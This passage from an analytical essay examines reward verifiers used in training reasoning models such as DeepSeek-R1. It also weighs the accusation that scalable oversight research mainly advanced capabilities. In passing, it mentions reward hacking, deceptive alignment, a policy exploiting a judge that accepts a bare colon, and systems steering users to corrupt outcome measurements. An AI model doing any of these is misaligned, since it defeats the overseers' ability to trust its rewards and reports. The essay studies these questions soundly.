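DeepSeek used a trained judge for part of R1's training data. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, it sampled several responses to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000, for supervised fine-tuning. Until then it had used only questions that rules could check. For some of the added questions, it gave the reference answer and the response to its language model DeepSeek-V3 and asked it to judge the response. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this a "generative reward model".

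The example prompt tells the judge to write an analysis first and then label the answer correct or incorrect. As in the earlier table, the judge still needs the answer key and differs from exact match mainly because it is trained. But the prompt defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, so the distinction between checking results and checking steps is less clear. Where the reference is only a final answer, the judge would have to assess the reasoning without anything to compare it to.

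DeepSeek's decision to avoid neural reward models on reasoning tasks applied to reinforcement learning, so it is consistent with using a judge to select responses for a dataset. A wrongly accepted response added one bad example to the dataset, but the policy could not learn to exploit the mistake. R1-Zero had no supervised stage, so the judge played no part in its training.

Trained judges recognise some equivalent answers that rules miss, but they also accept more wrong ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples of both. One strict rule-based checker rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the response had put it in a box. OpenAI's o3 accepted that answer, but also gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

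Which of the two is more accurate seems to depend on the kind of answer being checked. For MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi report figures from Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The values of J are 0.90 and 0.50, so the rule was clearly better. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that o3 agreed with the true labels in 158 of 168 cases (94.05%) chosen to test checkers on more complicated mathematical answers. The judges were different models, so the two results are not directly comparable. But competition answers are mostly short numbers, which are easy for a rule to check, and a judge's understanding of notation helps more when the answers are sets or families of functions.

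### A rule first, then a model

Rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a developer can have a model review only the rejections. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier this way. A response passes if the rule accepts it; otherwise, the model decides. This raised recall by about 3 percentage points over the rule alone and kept precision above 98%. The hybrid could also have better recall than the model alone, because small models sometimes overthink easy cases that a rule gets right.

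As before, α and β are the rule's error rates. Of the responses that the rule rejects, let a be the share of wrong ones that the model accepts, and b the share of correct ones that it rejects again. The hybrid's error rates are then

$$\alpha_{\text{hybrid}} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,a \qquad\qquad \beta_{\text{hybrid}} = \beta\, b$$

When a model checks only the answers that a rule rejected, it can accept the correct ones, so the combined false negative rate can't be higher than the rule's. The false positive rate can't be lower than the rule's, because the model can't catch wrong answers that the rule accepted, and it adds false positives of its own.

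Suppose a rule accepts no wrong answers but rejects 10% of correct ones, and a model then reviews the rejected answers, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are correct, the rule accepts 450 and the model adds 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so precision is 98%. If only 100 are correct, the rule accepts 90 and the model adds 8 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. Precision falls to about 84%, although the error rates of the rule and the model are the same.

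The rule also can't protect training from a response that exploits the judge model. Gupta and Joshi note that some judges approve a response that is just a colon. A rule would reject that response, but the hybrid would then send it to the judge, which might approve it.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* combines the two differently. It ties the reward to the rule's verdict on correctness and uses a trained model's scores for finer distinctions, such as when an answer gives only some of the required solutions. The order of the components matters here as much as whether one of them is trained. In Huang's design, a program accepts some responses and a trained model accepts others, so the source of the verdict varies by response.

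### Rewarding the probability of the right answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* proposes VeriFree, a method that keeps the answer key but never compares an answer with it. The policy writes only its reasoning. A program then appends the key's answer and calculates the reward, which is the probability that the policy assigns to this answer given the question and the reasoning.

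To see how this relates to exact match, call the question x, the reasoning z, the policy's final answer a and the key's answer k. Let π(a | x, z) be the probability that the policy writes a after reasoning z. An exact-match program gives 1 if a = k and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all the answers that the policy might write after the same reasoning, its reward is

$$\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = k\} = \pi(k \mid x, z)$$

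Every term in the sum is zero except the one for a = k, which equals VeriFree's reward. Averaging both sides over the reasoning the policy might produce shows that the two methods also have the same expected reward for the question.

Suppose that after some piece of reasoning the policy writes the key's answer with probability 0.8. An exact-match program gives a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. VeriFree gives 0.8 every time, so for this reasoning its reward has the same average but no variance, while the exact-match reward has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The paper proves that VeriFree's estimate of the direction in which to adjust the policy is also never noisier than the exact-match estimate.

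The difference is easiest to see on hard questions. If four pieces of reasoning assign probabilities of 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to the right answer, there is about a 93% chance that all four sampled answers are wrong. In that case, exact match returns four zeros and the policy learns nothing from the group. VeriFree still rewards the first piece of reasoning more than the others.

The equality holds only if there is a single correct string. In the earlier coin question, where the key was 1/2, a policy that writes 1/2 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.3 and 50% with probability 0.15 is right 95% of the time, but VeriFree's reward is only 0.5. On average, VeriFree behaves like the strictest possible answer matcher, with the same false negatives. The VeriFree paper acknowledges this assumption and reports that one reference answer was enough in practice. The equality also applies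 to the plain expected reward, so it does not hold exactly for GRPO, which divides by each group's standard deviation.

Small changes to the method also break the equality. Some related methods use the logarithm of the probability as the reward. Suppose one policy's reasoning gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, while another's always gives it 0.45. The first policy is right more often (50% against 45%), but the second gets a higher average logarithmic reward (−0.80 against −0.92).

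These related methods also give full weight to training the policy to write the key's answer, however poor the reasoning before it. In the VeriFree paper's example, the reasoning arrives at 7 apples when the key's answer is 6. Training with full weight would teach the policy to write 6 after an argument for 7. VeriFree multiplies this part of the update by the probability of the key's answer given the reasoning, which is low after such an argument.

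By the broad definition used here, VeriFree has no verifier, because nothing judges the answers the policy proposes. The paper suggests another reading, in which the policy contains an "implicit verifier" and training improves both at once. On that reading, the verifier is trained and is the policy itself. In other respects VeriFree resembles exact match, since it needs a stored answer for each question and gives one score for the whole response rather than a score for each step.

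### The majority's answer as the key

If there is no answer key, the policy can produce one. *TTRL* (2025) trains a policy on unlabelled problems by rewarding responses that match the policy's most common final answer, much as Shao and colleagues did in one of their comparisons. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a rule-based reward, and the code that computes it is hardly more complicated than an ordinary answer matcher.

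The difference is where the key comes from. Suppose 40% of responses to a question give the same wrong answer, 35% give the right one and the rest are scattered. If the vote reflects these shares, the checker accepts 40 of every 65 wrong responses and rejects every correct one. That makes α about 0.62, β equal to 1 and J about −0.62, so training favours the wrong answer. On a question where the right answer wins the vote, the same program makes no errors and J is 1. An error rate averaged over many questions would not show this difference between them.

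The error can also reinforce itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer receives the reward and then wins a larger share of the next vote. The paper proposes checking answers with an outside tool, which can overturn the majority.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. One is chance, because a small sample may have a different majority from the policy's responses as a whole. The other is bias, when the policy's most probable answer is itself wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote among 5 responses is wrong about 32% of the time, and a vote among 25 about 15%. If the policy is right only 40% of the time, extra responses make the vote less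 reliable, and the error rate rises from about 68% with 5 responses to about 85% with 25.

More sampling can therefore fix errors due to chance but not bias. Wang and colleagues point out that one generally can't detect the bias without outside supervision, because the votes look the same whether a confident majority is right or wrong. Their method addresses only chance, by making the updates more cautious on questions where the vote is unreliable.

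On the four questions, majority voting differs from exact match in two ways. It needs no external answer key, and it can be used on any new problem with a definite final answer, as long as the policy can answer it several times. Like exact match, it is a written program that checks only results.

### Is there a boundary?

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that there is a sharp distinction between learned and programmed checking. It describes a process reward model as a learned verifier that is opaque and open to gaming. The paper instead proposes a programmed check on each step, derived from the kinds of input and output that each building block of a program declares, and describes this check as "checked rather than predicted".

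For a single component, this seems right. A program applies a rule that people can read, whereas a trained model makes a prediction that may change with the wording. But the rule may establish little about whether an answer is correct. A check that a step returned a positive whole number would accept both 84 and 70 glasses of juice.

Whole systems are harder to place, and a scale running from programmed to learned does not help much. Majority voting would stand close to exact match at the programmed end, yet its idea of the right answer comes entirely from the policy. Cobbe's verifier would stand at the learned end, although its labels came from stored answers. The more useful question is often where the information about correctness comes from:

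| Method | What computes the score | Source of correctness | What best explains its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe's verifier | Trained model | Answer key, in training only | It has to generalise to problems without a key |
| Lightman's process reward model | Trained model | Human labels on steps | It judges the reasoning as well as the answer |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Trained model | Answer key | It recognises more ways of writing the answer |
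| Rule, then model | Program, then trained model | Answer key | The model can overturn rejections but not acceptances |
| VeriFree | The policy's own probabilities | Answer key | It counts only one way of writing the answer |
| Majority vote | Program | The policy's own answers | Nothing outside the policy can correct it |

The distinction between learned and programmed checking explains much about the judge and the hybrid, where a trained component replaces or supplements string rules. It explains almost nothing about majority voting, and it is misleading about VeriFree. VeriFree uses a trained model's probabilities and a strict matcher compares strings, but their expected rewards are the same.

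VeriFree is also relevant to the claim that R1-Zero had no verifier. For mathematics questions whose answers have only one acceptable form, DeepSeek could in principle have replaced the answer matcher with the policy's own probabilities and pursued the same expected reward, but it would still have needed the stored answers.

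## What the accusation against oversight research said

The two main texts that make the accusation are a short forum post about AI systems doing work that people can't judge and a statistical study of safety benchmarks. They date from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so neither discusses whether an answer matcher is a verifier. Neither claims outright that learned verifiers made reasoning models possible.

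### Krueger's post

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who later started a nonprofit called Evitable, published *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* in January 2023. The LessWrong post *My use of the phrase super human feedback* uses the term for techniques meant to give better feedback about a person's intentions than that person could give alone, and applies it to three proposals. In debate, AI systems argue for competing answers before a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to AI assistants. In recursive reward modeling, assistants trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones.

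Krueger starts with an example that people often use to motivate oversight research, an AI system that runs a company. Suppose the system proposes that a shipping firm sell half its fleet. The results will take years and depend on many other things, so the board may be unable to tell a good plan from a persuasive one. In that case the board also can't give reliable feedback for training, which better oversight is supposed to provide.

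Krueger objects to the goal. He thinks developers should not aim to build AI chief executives at all. They should train AI systems to behave robustly on simpler tasks, which people feel competent to judge by themselves or with conventional tools, and there should be broad agreement against anything more ambitious. From this point of view, he writes, scalable oversight does look mostly like capabilities research. With one unstated step filled in, the argument runs:

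1. Developers should confine AI systems to tasks that people can judge without help from other advanced AI systems.
2. Scalable oversight is mainly useful for training AI systems on tasks beyond that limit.
3. Therefore scalable oversight mainly helps developers build systems that they should not build.

Someone who would welcome an AI chief executive can reject the first line, and then the conclusion no longer follows, even if oversight does make AI systems more capable. Krueger objects to the purpose of oversight research and gives no example of a model that it had already improved.

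Krueger allows for one use that avoids the problem. Developers could have people review a system twice, once unaided and once with AI assistance, and deploy it only if both reviews find it safe. Suppose the unaided reviewers wrongly approve 10% of unsafe systems and the assisted ones 5%. Requiring both approvals lets through at most 5%, and only 0.5% if the two make independent mistakes. The hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues instead accepts a response if either of its parts does. Krueger's proposal also uses the assisted judgments to filter deployment, so they need not become a reward from which the system learns.

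Krueger considers the excuse that if safety researchers don't do this work, someone else will. He accepts that this can justify the research but advises extreme caution, because at some point the excuse stops being true and individual choices begin to shape what a field considers acceptable.

Krueger later added a note that shifted the post's emphasis. He wrote that his main concern was less that scalable oversight advances capabilities than that the case for its safety is somewhat circular. If people trust a new system because a trusted assistant helped them check it, they need a reason to trust that assistant. The reason might be that an earlier assistant helped check it, and so on back to the first. A proof by induction shows that a claim holds for the first case and that each case implies the next. Krueger argues that oversight research works on the second part, while nobody has yet built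 the safe first assistant. A plain answer matcher doesn't raise this problem, because using it doesn't require trusting another AI system.

### What the commenters disputed

One commenter replied that bigger models are the greater danger. The commenter argued that people who dislike AI systems doing work that humans can't evaluate should worry about developers building ever larger models and fine-tuning them to behave intelligently, because a model competent enough to run a company is dangerous even if nobody uses it to run one. The commenter would rather stop developers from creating such models, and thought that making a model of a given size more useful could plausibly reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. The commenter accepted that oversight makes models more useful, and disputed only that this is a reason to avoid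 it.

The same commenter warned against a future in which developers train ever smarter systems but can fine-tune them only with "external feedback signals from the world", and predicted that this would end in reward hacking or deception. Rewards from answer keys and unit tests also leave out any human judgment of how a system reached its result, though they are not quite signals from the world. The commenter therefore anticipated by two years a safety objection to relying on outcome rewards alone.

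A commenter in the thread, apparently Krueger, replied that the two restraints belong together, since a society worried enough to limit the size of models would probably also limit what developers train them to do. The same commenter added that the training method matters, because without reinforcement learning or something similar, developers probably won't get agents (systems that pursue goals by acting) for a long time. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a program could ask a passive question-answering system for the best next action, carry it out, report the result and repeat.

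Another commenter thought that safety researchers should leave the area because commercial developers would enter it anyway. The commenter argued that, as models improve, developers who want superhuman systems will need superhuman training signals, and companies seeking profit are unlikely to neglect the problem once they can make progress on it. The commenter made an exception for supervision of specific matters of human value, such as wellbeing. A participant in *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes as common the similar view that people who want to reduce AI risk should avoid problems that will almost certainly be solved by default, including any that developers must solve before they can build powerful AI.

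This objection fits awkwardly with the accusation about capabilities. If companies would have developed the same techniques anyway, oversight researchers can only have changed when the techniques arrived. Suppose companies would have found a method in 2029 and oversight researchers publish it in 2027. The side effect is that the method is used two years earlier, but those two years are also extra time to use it for safety.

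A final commenter applied the accusation to Krueger's own proposal. Krueger had written that making AI systems do simple things safely would probably require them to learn from fewer examples, since there isn't enough human labour to supply all the feedback. But learning from fewer examples is a general capability. The commenter concluded that most safety research that has much to do with machine learning has the drawback of advancing capabilities somewhat, and that researchers should plan for this. The reply largely agreed, but still favoured a norm of doing less ambitious things properly.

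### The argument from benchmarks

*Safetywashing* tries to settle such disputes by measurement. Its authors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, who introduced the term "capabilities externality", so the study continues their earlier argument and is not independent support for it. It gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score by combining the model's results on 12 standard benchmarks, weighted so that the scores differed as much as possible between models. It then tested how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by that score.

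For scalable oversight, the study examined two sets of questions. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search doesn't easily answer, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. GPQA had a correlation of 77.7% with the capabilities score, and QuALITY had one of 88.8%. The standard capabilities benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so by this measure both sets are ordinary tests of capability. Some other safety measures gave quite different results. For example, more capable models generally did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, with a correlation of −66.8%.

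*Safetywashing* infers from this that many scalable oversight methods, which researchers develop using such datasets, tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". It adds that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for process-based feedback and for improving performance in mathematics, rather than for work on specific safety problems.

The correlations support the narrower conclusion that a higher GPQA score is no evidence that a model is safer. They show little about oversight methods, because oversight experiments usually use the same questions to measure something else. Suppose a model alone answers 60% of the questions correctly, a person alone 35%, and the person 70% after hearing two copies of the model debate. The model is the same throughout, so the rise from 35% to 70% measures how much the debate helped the person. A comparison of 26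 different models can't detect that effect. *Safetywashing* makes this distinction when it discusses calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but across models it mostly tracks accuracy.

The criticism is stronger if someone then uses the assisted person's verdicts as rewards. In the example, a model that is right 60% of the time might well improve if it were trained on verdicts that are right 70% of the time. Whether an oversight method increases capability therefore depends partly on what developers do with its verdicts, which a correlation between benchmarks doesn't show.

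Under the heading of dubious intuitive arguments, *Safetywashing* also gives a version of the accusation that needs no statistics. According to this argument, scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work. Labels from ordinary annotators will not be good enough for sufficiently advanced systems, so developers will need better feedback than people can give. Oversight researchers would therefore be solving a problem that capabilities researchers will reach later. The paper also presents the opposite argument, that nobody could supervise superhuman systems without scalable oversight, and considers such reasoning a poor guide in either direction. A critic who quotes the passage as the paper's finding therefore overstates it, though the conclusion about repackaged methods comes close to the same view.

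### The negative alignment tax

Defenders of oversight research can reply that a gain in capability is an advantage. An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by choosing a safer method, and a high tax discourages them from using it. For a performance measure P,

$$\text{alignment tax} = P_{\text{ordinary method}} - P_{\text{safer method}}$$

If an ordinary method solves 70% of a set of problems and a safer one solves 75%, the tax is −5 percentage points. Developers then have a reason to adopt the safer method even if they don't care about safety.

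In May 2023, OpenAI reported that process supervision, which trains a reward model on labels for individual reasoning steps, had "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI argued that it was safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding only the result may reinforce a bad process that happens to end well. It hoped that the better performance would lead more developers to use the method.

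The same announcement opens by claiming a new state of the art in mathematical problem solving, which a critic can cite as a capabilities externality. In the example above, the five points that give a company a reason to adopt the safer method are also five points of extra capability. The two sides disagree about whether the world is better off when safety and capability arrive together, even if they agree on every measurement. OpenAI also published its full set of step labels to encourage related research, which spread any benefit from the labels to other developers.

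OpenAI measured the gain in mathematics, but for the gain in safety it offered only an argument about how the method works. In the mathematics test, the reward model chose among finished solutions, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the same model were used to train a policy, which could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI said it didn't know how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

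Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, was less optimistic about a broader kind of process supervision, in which people closely guide an AI system through the whole process of producing its output. Commenting on the Alignment Forum as janleike, he expected such approaches to "sacrifice some competitiveness" and perhaps to need much more human time. He thought the loss might be acceptable for automated alignment research, which does not have to compete in a market. Labelling the steps of a short solution is a much smaller job than supervising a long project, so his view is consistent with the result in mathematics. But it suggests that the negative tax may not apply to process supervision in general.

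Others have since made a general case for techniques with a negative tax. They argue that commercial pressure towards more capable AI is so strong that a safety technique has the best chance of wide use if companies would lose business without it. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots less toxic and more useful, and which all the leading developers adopted. One objection is that the safety and the usefulness may come from separable parts of the method. Raters reward both harmless and helpful responses, but a company could tell them to consider only helpfulness, and so keep the gain in usefulness and lose the safety. Another objection is that even if the benefits of alignment work outweigh the effort on average, a dangerous system may be easier to build than a safe one of equal power.

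Some defenders also cited o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, as the strongest evidence yet that rewarding each step improves both capability and safety. The clearest attempt to credit a reasoning model to oversight research thus seems to have come from these defenders, who meant it as praise. The attempt was weakly supported because, as a commenter pointed out at the time, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation on o1 that it had used process supervision.

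### How large the side effect might be

If a technique improves both safety and capability, what matters is how much it does of each. In an online exchange about capability externalities, one participant proposed to count the progress in safety, s, and subtract the acceleration of AI development, c, multiplied by some rate of exchange X:

$$\text{net value} = s - Xc$$

If one unit of acceleration cancels X units of safety, a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration is better than an equally laborious one that yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration as long as X is below 9. A strict rule against side effects would always choose the second project. The rule's defenders answered that researchers can't estimate these quantities well and have strong incentives to flatter their own work, so a simple rule of minimizing side effects may lead to better decisions than case-by-case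 accounting.

They also disagreed about the size of c. The participant who proposed the formula guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The participant reasoned that extra researchers add little when many already work on the same problems and computing power is the main constraint. The participant called this a rough guess, and it covers safety research on average, so a single idea could still have a much larger effect.

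Critics of oversight research blamed an OpenAI alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, for making ChatGPT arrive sooner and drawing billions of dollars into competing projects. Defenders replied that the excitement came from OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT free to the public. Anthropic had trained a very similar model much earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. If the defenders are right, the release accelerated the field more than the research did. But OpenAI could hardly have released ChatGPT in that form if nobody had done the research.

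The two sides disagreed partly about what "capability" means. One side counted anything that makes AI products more valuable, including fewer confident falsehoods, while the other counted only general abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction. A more honest chatbot might sell better without being more intelligent, and that would count as a gain in capability only under the broader definition.

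### Three readings of the accusation

The accusation can mean at least three things, which differ in what they blame for the gain in capability.

| Reading | Claim | Closest support in the critics' texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reasoning models needed learned verifiers that came from oversight research | *Safetywashing* on process-based feedback and mathematics, but it does not make the claim |
| B | Training driven by verification of any kind makes models more capable | *Safetywashing* on truthfulness and accuracy, but it does not make the claim |
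| C | Feedback on tasks that people can't judge makes models more capable | *Quick thoughts* and the argument about late-stage capabilities in *Safetywashing* |

Reading A claims that oversight research produced the learned verifiers, that developers used them to train reasoning models, and that the models depended on them. *Safetywashing* supports at most the first part, by remarking that the field had drifted towards process-based feedback and mathematics. It doesn't claim that any later model needed the results. Krueger's post does not mention verifiers. The claim about o1 comes closer to Reading A, but the people who made it were defending such research, and they said only that step rewards had helped, not that o1 needed them.

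Neither critic states reading B either. The closest is another of the dubious arguments that *Safetywashing* lists, that research on truthfulness is just capabilities research because truthfulness mostly means accuracy. By itself, reading B is not an accusation against anyone in particular, since it applies to teachers who write answer keys and programmers who write test suites, most of whom have presumably never heard of scalable oversight. It becomes an accusation against oversight research only with the added claim that this research supplied the checks or improved them.

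Reading C fits what the critics wrote much better, though each of them qualifies it. Krueger ties it to his view of what developers should build, and *Safetywashing* doesn't endorse the argument about late-stage capabilities. Outside the two main texts, the LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* also supports this reading, warning that "alignment bottlenecks are also capabilities bottlenecks". It lists weaknesses that make current AI systems bad at alignment research, including their inability to reason in domains without ground truth (an established right answer). It finds that these weaknesses resemble the ones that make AI systems bad at AI research in general, so fixing one set might well help with the other.

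Leike's own account of the field adds some support to the critics' case. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he discussed fuzzy tasks that may have no single correct answer, such as deciding which of two replies is less offensive, or whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. He asked how developers could fully elicit what a model can do on such tasks, and offered scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise, as one of two broad approaches. Eliciting an ability means bringing out something the model already has, so a critic and a defender could still disagree about whether this counts as a gain in capability, though the difference may not matter much to a customer who pays for the model's work.

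Reading C is also largely a prediction. Leike said developers could pay people to judge most of these tasks for now, but that this would eventually stop working. The argument about late-stage capabilities likewise concerns systems too advanced for ordinary annotators. If the prediction is right, better oversight should help most with work such as business strategy or philosophy, and least with contest mathematics, where the problem setter already knows the answer.

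## Whether outcome rewards bear the accusation out

R1-Zero's training run is good evidence about what improves a model's reasoning, but much weaker evidence about where the training methods came from. Each reading of the accusation needs a claim about both to count against oversight research.

### Reading A: did reasoning models need learned verifiers?

The easiest part of reading A to test is its claim that reasoning models depended on learned verifiers. R1-Zero succeeded without a trained model judging its responses, so a reasoning model does not need a learned verifier in its training loop. This doesn't prove that learned verifiers contributed nothing, since they could have helped without being necessary.

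Earlier experiments suggest that they did help. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, started with a prompted 70-billion-parameter model that got 54.3% of school arithmetic problems wrong. When they trained it on its own responses with correct final answers, the error rate fell to 36.4%. When they instead chose the training responses with a learned outcome reward model, it fell to 31.5%. Although that reward model had learned from the same answer key, the scores from such models agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and with the key-based labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that training on the key taught the reward model to check reasoning, because a model can learn to recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer.

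*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for Mistral-7B, a small open model:

| Further training | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Imitation of its own correct responses | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with a process reward model | 84.1% | 33.0% |

All three methods got their information about correctness from answer keys, so the learned verifiers seem to have made better use of it. They may not account for the whole difference, because PPO keeps drawing new responses from the improving model, whereas the imitation run used a fixed set. *DeepSeekMath* later found that imitating fresh correct responses works better than imitating a fixed set, even when the same rule selects both.

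The claim that learned verifiers came from oversight research is also partly right. *Math-Shepherd* credits the human labelling of steps to Uesato and colleagues and to Lightman's team at OpenAI, and both groups had safety in mind. Uesato and colleagues worried that a system trained only on results might corrupt the measurement of those results, for example by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They argued that feedback on each action removes the incentive to do this, and suggested debate and amplification to help people give that feedback. *Math-Shepherd* instead aimed to avoid the cost of expert annotation.

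### What GRPO carried over

The best remaining link for Reading A is R1-Zero's algorithm, GRPO. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, whose reward models followed *Math-Shepherd*, a paper on process supervision. *DeepSeekMath* tried both outcome and process rewards, and the process rewards did better in a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Peiyi Wang worked on both *Math-Shepherd* and R1-Zero. Wang was *Math-Shepherd*'s lead author while an intern at DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits Wang and Daya Guo with equal shares in creating R1-Zero. DeepSeek also followed oversight research. *DeepSeekMath* notes that about 20% of the labels in OpenAI's carefully annotated set of reasoning steps were wrong, and proposes developing algorithms that tolerate unreliable rewards. It cites OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and predicts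 that such alignment methods "will bring a fundamental change to the learning algorithms".

It is less clear that much of this carried over to R1-Zero. GRPO appealed to DeepSeek because it saves memory and because it compares responses to the same question, as the data used to train reward models usually does. The second reason involves learned verifiers, but GRPO's formula needs only a number for each response. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had also already compared responses with alternatives, scoring sampled programs relative to baseline programs. DeepSeek later got PPO to perform nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main contribution to R1-Zero may have been to save computing power.

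The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* can't isolate the contribution of the learned reward model. GRPO with a reward model did better than imitation with a rule, but the two runs differed in algorithm as well as scorer, since GRPO penalises bad responses and imitation does not. The comparison did not include a run of GRPO with the rule, which would have separated the two effects.

Learned verifiers may have influenced R1-Zero partly through the problems they caused. In 2024 DeepSeek retrained its reward model as the policy improved, because a reward model trained on earlier responses may not be able to supervise a better policy. It later gave the resources this retraining required as one reason to use programs instead. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. The paper does not explain where Song got the idea for the rewards.

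DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to the training data for R1-Zero's base model, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. OpenAI trained some of its models with learned reward models. Nobody has measured whether this affected R1-Zero, but it is another reason not to treat R1-Zero as a test of what would have happened without learned verifiers.

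### Reading B: which research led to outcome rewards?

R1-Zero is good evidence for reading B as a claim about capability. Correct verdicts probably account for most of the model's improvement, although some models also improve with random rewards.

In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 40%. If training raises its success rate to 60%, its most common answer changes from wrong to right, but a large batch of attempts would almost certainly have included a right answer even before training. DeepSeek concluded that training had made the model's output more reliable without improving its fundamental abilities. The model was smaller than R1-Zero and was trained with learned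 rewards, so the finding may not apply to R1-Zero. Even if it does, greater reliability helps someone who asks a question only once.

Blaming oversight research also assumes that this research caused developers to train models on such verdicts. The primary papers show that much of the method came from outside oversight research.

Game-playing programs learned from results well before language models did. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random parameters, learned by playing against itself, and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), under the rules, a finished game scores −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win, and this score is the reward. AlphaZero also had a trained network that predicted the result from earlier positions,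 but the network learned from those rule-based scores, much as an outcome reward model learns from an answer key.

Researchers working on code took a similar approach. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to translate questions into database queries and computed its rewards by running the queries. The queries returned the right result 59.4% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the best earlier system, though some of that gain came from building the structure of the query language into the model. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) recounts that, by 2022, a system called CompCoder was trained with rewards for code that compiled, and CodeRL with rewards for code that passed unit tests. In CodeRL, Le and colleagues gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test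 and +1.0 if it passed them all. They used tests because test results show directly whether a program works, and ordinary fine-tuning made no use of them.

For reasoning in ordinary language, the closest ancestor is STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write reasoning and an answer for each question, kept the responses whose answers matched the key, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. They showed that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model writes reasoning r̂ and answer ŷ for question x, and the key contains y, the direction in which to change the model is

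$$\nabla J = \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y} = y\}\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}, \hat{r} \mid x)\right]$$

The indicator is 0 for every wrong answer, so wrong responses drop out of the sum, just as they drop out of the fine-tuning data. In the earlier question about the divisors of 36, where one of four responses was right, the indicator gives the right response a weight of 1 and the others 0. GRPO gives the right response +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so it also pushes the model away from the wrong responses.

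Zelikman and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense of having people write out reasoning, and *STaR* does not present its method as a way to supervise AI systems. Their inspiration was Expert Iteration, in which an apprentice model plays against itself, learns from a slower expert and then replaces it. Uesato and colleagues also used Expert Iteration in all their reinforcement learning experiments. Training on final answers therefore has a documented origin in self-play that does not depend on scalable oversight.

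The work of Uesato and colleagues is the best candidate for an influence from oversight research. With majority voting, a model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained on people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. The final answers were one to four tokens long per question, whereas the worked solutions were hundreds. A developer who cared only about accuracy could take this as a reason to buy final answers rather than worked solutions.

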